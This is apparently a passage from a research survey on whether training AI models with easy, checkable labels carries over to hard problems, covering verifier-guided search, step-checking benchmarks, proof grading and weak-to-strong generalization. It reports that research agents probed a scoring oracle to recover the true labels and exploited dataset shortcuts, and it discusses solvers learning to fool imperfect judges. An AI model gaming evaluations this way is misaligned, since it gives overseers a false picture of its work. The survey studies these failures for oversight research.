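Hard problems make over-optimisation worse partly because correct solutions are rarer, so a larger share of the solutions the judge accepts are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If half the solver's solutions are correct, 90% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 2% are correct, that figure falls to 16%. If the judge is also less accurate on these problems, accepting 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, it falls to 5%, and the solver would be rewarded mostly for wrong solutions.

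Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how many problems a solver gets right as it produces more solutions under a judge's guidance. At each step, the solver wrote several possible continuations and the judge kept those it rated most promising. The researchers compared this search with having the solver write the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right.

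The table shows how many percentage points better or worse the guided search with DeepSeekMath 7B did. One judge estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other was a process reward model.

| Test problems | Outcome estimate, 1 solution | Outcome estimate, 32 solutions | Process judge, 1 solution | Process judge, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
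| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search helped when it produced one solution and hurt when it produced 32, especially on harder problems. In at least 77% of failed searches that used the outcome judge, the judge at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded.

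Leaving level 5 out of the training made the loss with 32 solutions nine points worse for the outcome judge but only about one point worse for the process judge, so most of the loss was present even when the training included level 5. The measure also favors independent sampling, because it counts a correct solution among the 32 even if nobody can tell which one it is.

### Finding the first wrong step

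Testing judges separately shows more directly where they make mistakes. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is correct. The 3,400 solutions cover four sets of problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

Zheng and colleagues trained one judge on PRM800K, a set of human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems. The two olympiad sets are harder than MATH, so the judge's results on them are nearly a direct test of easy-to-hard transfer. The table compares the judge with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

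| Problem set | First error found, trained judge | Sound solutions accepted, trained judge | First error found, o1-mini | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 88.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 80.2% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.3% | 74.8% | 51.8% |

The trained judge failed to find the first error in 47% of flawed arithmetic solutions and 70% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. It accepted most error-free solutions at every difficulty level, so its decline on harder problems was mainly in catching mistakes. Some of that decline may come from length, because flawed olympiad solutions averaged about nine steps and flawed arithmetic solutions about five.

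On Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step (last column). This is a problem for outcome reward models, because labels based on an answer key would train them to rate all of these solutions as good.

People also found the checking difficult. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and could see a reference solution, but Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

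Judges soon improved. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained on about 1.5 million examples. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a judge that accepts everything gets zero. The newer judge scored 82.4 on school arithmetic and 66.3 on Omni-MATH, compared with 68.2 and 44.3 for the judge trained on PRM800K. It scored higher throughout, but its score was still 16 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest.

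Its larger 72B version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, a harder test by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025). The test contains 200 solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. The solutions came from stronger models than those in ProcessBench and the marking was stricter, so harder problems may explain only part of the drop.

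Weak judges accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of wrong ones. GPT-5 did much better, with an average accuracy of 87% on correct and wrong steps. But GPT-5 may have trained on a lot of hard mathematics, so its success doesn't show that a judge trained on easy problems would do as well.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether judging is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each marked their own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had solved correctly. This supports the hope behind trained judges, but a judge can match the solver's score without checking anything. If 60% of the steps are right, a judge that accepts every step is correct on 60% of them, so only accuracy above that is evidence of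 skill.

### Harder problems or better solvers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, but how often they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. ProcessBench found almost the opposite for its trained judge.

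A difference between the tasks could explain this. Zhou and colleagues asked only whether the final answer was right, so a judge could solve the problem itself and compare answers. ProcessBench requires the judge to find the first step where the reasoning goes wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of the solver mattered more for catching errors, because stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Pandit and colleagues saw the same with olympiad solutions: all three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than the two stronger solvers' errors. A judge that works well at the start of RL may therefore become less reliable as the solver improves, even if the problems stay the same.

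Outside mathematics too, a judge's performance can depend on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether models could replace human graders of German legal reasoning. When compared with one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check against a key, so a judge has to assess the argument itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors, which gave 48 proofs to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

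Two human experts agreed at 0.76. Every model the researchers tested stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on proofs with artificially inserted errors, its agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with the reference material but reached only 0.06 without it. The sample is small, and inserted errors may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

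Several changes to the grading method helped. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly rate those arguments, with more ratings for the most promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46, with an earlier prompt and majority voting, to 0.63. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general judge agreed poorly with people, while five specialised judges did well on the same 80 examples. *GTBench* (2026) still used three human graders for its graduate-level graph theory proofs because its researchers considered a model judge unreliable on its own.

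Requiring several judges to agree can reduce false acceptances. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive models graded 435 competition proofs, of which experts had passed 94. The published rates imply these counts:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Good proofs accepted | Bad proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least two judges accept | 77 | 21 |
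| All three judges accept | 55 | 7 |

The stricter rule removed two-thirds of the false acceptances but also rejected 22 more good proofs. The solvers had not trained against these judges, so the seven mistakes don't show how well the rule would work under RL, where a solver could learn to write proofs that all three judges wrongly accept.

Ospanov and colleagues' improved grading method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme. Competition organisers write these for their problems, but unsolved problems have neither.

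## How far beyond checkable difficulty the evidence reaches

To score a transfer test, researchers need the right answers to its hard problems, so a person, a program or a later event must be able to settle each problem. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts their experiments to questions that people have labelled reliably. Oversight mainly concerns problems outside that range, so the evidence about them has to be indirect.

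### Where tests rely on the right answers

Researchers often use the correct answers before the final scoring. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free probes, whose scores don't show which end of the scale means "true", so they chose the direction with the higher AUROC. They also took the activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on arithmetic problems. Both choices required an answer key, and an overseer without one would have to make them some other way, perhaps with worse results. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) also checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks.

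An answer key written by people also limits what a test can detect. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts correctly answer about 90% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Suppose an expert wrote the key for 100 hard questions and got ten wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90, while a model that gave the answers the expert believed would score 100.

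### The hardest problems in the main tests

The table compares the easy labels that each study used with the hardest problems in its test.

| Study | Easy training labels | Hardest test problems | Source of the answers | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | 3rd-grade science | College science | Exam keys | 70 billion parameters | 57% of the benefit of college examples |
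| Kordi and colleagues | Easiest tenth of a benchmark | Hardest tenth | Benchmark keys | 14 billion | Gains mostly near the training level |
| Ding and colleagues | Easiest of seven levels of competition mathematics | Hardest competition problems | Contest keys | GPT-3.5-Turbo, size undisclosed | Best results near the training level |
| Sun and colleagues | Competition mathematics, levels 1 to 3 | Level 5 | Benchmark keys | 34 billion | A judge improved voting, but RL added few hard problems |
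| Mallen and colleagues | Easiest quarter of the questions | Hardest quarter | Dataset labels | 12 billion | Probes recovered about 75% of the gap |
| Burns and colleagues | Chess puzzles rated up to 1,300 | Puzzles rated above 2,000 | Puzzle database | GPT-4 family | No gain over zero-shot |
| Lee and colleagues | 16-digit addition | 100-digit addition | A program | Small transformer | High accuracy |
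| Canavan and colleagues | Which of two numbers is larger | Arithmetic solutions, political statements, computer commands | Dataset labels | 70 billion | No method reliable |

Specialists, contestants or a short program could answer the hardest problems in every row. Most are also easy to check against a key. The tested problems therefore vary widely in how hard they are to solve, but very little in how hard they are to check.

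Most of the large models in the table are open models released by 2024, which are far less capable than the frontier models of 2026. The exceptions are GPT-3.5-Turbo and the GPT-4 family, OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier, and they too benefited from easy training mostly near the training level. It is hard to guess how a current frontier model would do, because it has more knowledge for easy labels to elicit but can also attempt problems much further from anything a person can label.

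### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to imitate the future situation by letting a weak AI model play the part of the human supervisor. (Collin Burns was also the first author of the work on contrast-consistent search.) They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

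PGR = (Student − Weak) / (Ceiling − Weak)

"Weak" is the supervisor's score, "Student" is the score of the strong model trained on its labels, and "Ceiling" is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. If these scores are 60, 70 and 80, the PGR is 50%.

This differs from the supervision gap recovered (SGR), which starts from the strong model's zero-shot score. If the strong model in this example scored 75 before any training, the weak labels lowered its score by five points, yet the PGR is 50%. On chess puzzles, some strong models did worse after training on labels from a much weaker supervisor than they did zero-shot.

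The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered near zero percent of the gap with the weakest supervisors and above 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student. In reward modelling, where the student predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

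Reward modelling is the task closest to real oversight, because developers train assistants against reward models. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why its results differ from those on the language tasks. Part of the reason may be that human preferences among chatbot answers are not prominent in a pretrained model. When the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred, the PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

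They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own firm answer)

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how far the student's probabilities are from a target, and α sets the weight given to the student's own answer. Giving that answer some weight raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It helped less, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size. The method also converted probabilities into firm answers with a cutoff that split each batch in half, which suits data with equal numbers of each answer. Someone looking for rare failures would have to estimate the right split from the weak labels.

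### Noisy labels and clean easy labels

A model trained on labels from a weak supervisor can fail by copying the supervisor's mistakes. A model trained on easy problems with correct labels has no such mistakes to copy, but it can still learn a rule that works only on easy problems.

Label errors do more harm when the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with equal accuracy but different kinds of error. The student became much more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but it hardly improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method.

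This makes the better results on language tasks less reassuring. Larger students copied the small models' errors less than smaller students did, but nobody had trained them to predict small models. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to predict. Burns and colleagues expect this difference to make their results look better than those from real human supervision.

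The researchers also tested easy-to-hard generalization directly by training models on correctly labeled chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1,300. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles. Elo ratings, like the Rasch model, predict success from the difference between the solver's rating and the puzzle's. A player rated 1,200 should solve about 15% of puzzles rated 1,500 and 1% of those rated 2,000. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here because they describe the whole solution, while the models had to give only the first move.

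For language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Including harder questions in the training set generally improved accuracy, even when the number of questions stayed the same and every label was correct. The transfer problem therefore persists without label errors, although large models trained on easy questions often did well. Transfer was better in a preliminary test that used GPT-4's difficulty ratings, but those ratings were noisy and may have let hard questions into the easy set. The researchers are unsure whether noisy labels or correct labels on easy questions better represent future oversight.

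### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to use weak labels more selectively. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model identifies where it needs the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak models and adjusts how much the student relies on each. The student typically relied most on the best one, although it had no information about their accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) also tries to learn which labels to trust, but describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels.

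These methods address noise, but small models still stand in for people. The strong and weak models in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* differed only in size, and the paper notes that future strong models may also differ in how they reason and plan.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found that a small model can teach a stronger one if the student learns from how the teacher changed and doesn't imitate the teacher itself. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics and calculated

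shift = log P(answer after RL) − log P(answer before RL)

The researchers used the shift, which is positive for answers that RL made more likely, as the student's reward. The 7-billion-parameter student initially solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while the teacher solved 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered its score to roughly 50%, but training it on the shift raised its score to 63.1%. However, the teacher had learned from rewards that a program could check. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can pass on good feedback, but it doesn't show where to get that feedback for problems nobody can check.

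Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, examined RL with weak feedback: very few training problems, noisy rewards, or rewards that the model derives from its own outputs. Success depended on whether the model's written reasoning already supported its answers before RL, not on how varied its outputs were. A small Llama model that had failed under all three conditions succeeded after more pretraining on the subject and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. So success with weak feedback also depends on what the model learned beforehand, and the reasoning used for fine-tuning needs a source.

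The highest PGR comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat answer people preferred, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The supervisor model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

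But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score calculated from the true labels, feedback that overseers would not have. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they used the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgement.

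Their coding task also had a difficulty gap, with easy to medium problems for training and harder ones for testing. Agents found shortcuts in it, such as working out which language model had written a program and how often that model was right. Methods based on these patterns also worked on the harder test problems. A harder test therefore exposes a shortcut only if its cue stops working there, and researchers who build the easy and hard sets in the same way may keep the cue in both.

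### Hiding expert answers from the overseer

One way to get closer to real oversight is sandwiching, a proposal Burns and colleagues mention, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people with different expertise. For example, medical students could label the cases they find easy and train a model on them. Specialists would then grade its answers to hard cases, without showing the students the grades until the end.

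Such a test would include human errors, which small models may not reproduce. It could also use problems that the specialist can check but the overseer would struggle to. Burns and colleagues suggest a more extreme version, in which 3rd-grade pupils supervise the strongest models.

The design can't include problems that the specialists can't solve either. The model was probably also trained on a lot of specialists' writing, so expert-level answers may be unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in that text, and a model might represent it in a form that is harder to elicit.

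They tried to avoid the leakage in an experiment with images. The strong models had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a category name. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. A probe trained on AlexNet's labels, using the better strong model's activations, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels. That is a PGR of about 42%, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that pretraining never tied to human answers. However, people can still easily check whether a picture is in the right category.

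### Formal proofs of open problems

A proof checker can grade solutions to problems that no person has solved, because it checks each step of a proof and doesn't need an answer key. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI with 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Each problem has a formal statement in Lean, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

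This extends testing well past the hardest problems in the table above. But it would test transfer only if researchers trained a model on easy problems alone, without feedback from Lean on hard ones.

Success in such a test would be strong evidence, but failure would be hard to interpret. A low score could mean that the easy training carried over badly, or that some of the problems have no proof that any current system could find within the budget.

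As with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, the formal statement also has to match the intended question. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Specialists can usually compare a short statement with its formal version even when the proof is unreadable, but they need a precise statement to start from. Lean can't check whether a plan for testing an AI system is wise or whether an answer was honest.

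### Outcomes that arrive later

Hase and colleagues count a question as hard when experts have a reliable but slow or expensive way to answer it, such as running an experiment. A researcher can ask a model to predict the result, then grade the prediction when the result arrives. Forecasts of elections, drug trials and software failures can be graded the same way. Nobody knows the answers during training, so the model can't have memorised them.

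Such tests can include questions that experts answer badly, but they are slow, and chance adds noise to the results. If a model predicts 70% of 400 outcomes correctly, the standard error is about 2.3 points. A small difference between training on easy problems and training on hard ones would be difficult to detect even after years of waiting.

Results also reveal only what someone measures. A drug trial shows what happened to the patients who took the drug, not what another drug would have done for them. In the vault example, watching the video later would not reveal that a fake had replaced the diamond. And waiting for results is a poor way to test advice if its failure would be catastrophic or would take decades to show.

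### Tasks on which models already beat people

On some narrow tasks, machines are better than people and the right answer is still available. Chess programs can find the best move in positions where grandmasters can't. Ordinary programs can add numbers of any length. In the test on the gender of bloggers, the bloggers had stated their own gender, which human annotators often got wrong.

Researchers could use such tasks to train a model on examples that people label well and test it on examples that people get wrong. This would show directly whether the model follows the truth or human judgement. It is the comparison that matters most for oversight, and researchers could make it without waiting for more capable models.

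The right answers to these tasks come from exact rules, a stronger program or a recorded fact. The chess puzzles used by Burns and colleagues aren't beyond human ability, since good players can solve puzzles rated 2,000. Their models' pretraining data also included strong human play, in games by players rated 1,800 or higher. Even a clear success in chess would provide little evidence about work where no stronger program exists, because the model's knowledge and people's typical mistakes would both be different.

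### Frontier results in mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch AI, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of the same name. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives the more exact figure of 97.6%. Later that month, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported that Astra had solved the last remaining problem.

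Before the release, an internal version of Astra had produced results on ten well-known open questions, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at an earlier model's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each result, though according to the post these may not all prove what is claimed. An OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success, so the ten results don't give a success rate.

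These results, together with the proofs on Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, are good evidence that AI can now solve problems that specialists could not. They don't show that training on easy problems produced the ability. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but it has not published a list of the training problems and their labels.

Several training histories could produce the same scores. The model may have practised mostly on school problems and carried the skill over to harder ones. It may have trained on thousands of research-level questions with known answers. Or it may have attempted very hard problems and been rewarded by a program that checked its numerical answers or Lean proofs. Only the first would be easy-to-hard transfer, because the other two involve training on hard problems with reliable labels, which overseers lack in less precise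 fields.

To tell these apart, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with labels only on easy problems and one with labels on hard problems too. Comparing their scores on new hard problems would give an SGR for a frontier model. Nobody can calculate it from Astra's score alone, because it is uncertain whether that score corresponds to either condition.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small, but the best model in mathematics was not the best in software engineering, even though software can also be checked with automatic tests.

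### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Contamination can make transfer look better than it is, even when it doesn't bias the comparison between easy and hard training.

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 hard questions correctly zero-shot. It has also memorised the answers to another 15, but it doesn't produce them until some training shows it how to respond. Easy training brings out those 15 answers and nothing else. Hard training brings out the same 15 and also teaches the model to solve five new problems:

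| Questions | Zero-shot | After easy training | After hard training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 75% |
| Without the 15 memorised answers | 30 | 30 | 35 | 0% |

The easy training contributed nothing to solving hard problems, but the SGR on the full test would suggest it worked well. Removing exact copies of the test questions from the training data may not be enough, because a paraphrase, a forum discussion of the answer or a very similar problem can have much the same effect as an exact copy.

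Hase and colleagues recommend tests that are private or newer than the model's training data. Open problems protect better against memorisation, because there is no written solution to memorise until somebody publishes one. According to the post on Astra's ten results, other models have since proved one of them, a result in algebra that non-sofic groups exist. Those later proofs are weaker evidence of independent ability, even if the models never saw Astra's argument, because whoever wrote the prompts already knew which answer to look for.

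Keeping test questions out of the training data rules out contamination as an explanation for a high score, but it doesn't show that the model trained only on easy problems. The model could have trained on many other problems that are equally hard.

### Extending a curve from a few points

It is tempting to measure how transfer declines over checkable problems and extend the curve to problems nobody can check. The results of Hase and colleagues show how little a few points determine. In their test on college questions, the SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. If college counts as grade 14, those are gaps of 6 and 11 grades. The rows below all fit both measurements exactly:

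| Assumed shape of the decline | 6 grades | 11 grades | 20 grades | 28 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 74% | 57% | 26% | −1% |
| Same percentage lost with each grade | 74% | 57% | 36% | 23% |
| No further loss after 11 grades | 74% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

At a gap of 28 grades, easy training could be useless or could keep more than half of its value. The measurements are also rough, since the drop from 74% to 57% is only about nine questions. More data points would narrow the possibilities within the measured range, but an unsolved research problem has no school grade, so nobody could place it on the horizontal axis. It can't be placed on Kordi and colleagues' ten-bin scale either.

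The shape of the performance curve can also change where the cause of failure changes. Compounding errors lower performance steadily as problems get harder, while a missing fact can take a model from success to failure in one step. A model that gives the answer a competent checker would believe shows no decline on problems where the checker is right, so its curve would be flat up to the limit of what people can check, regardless of how it performs on harder problems.
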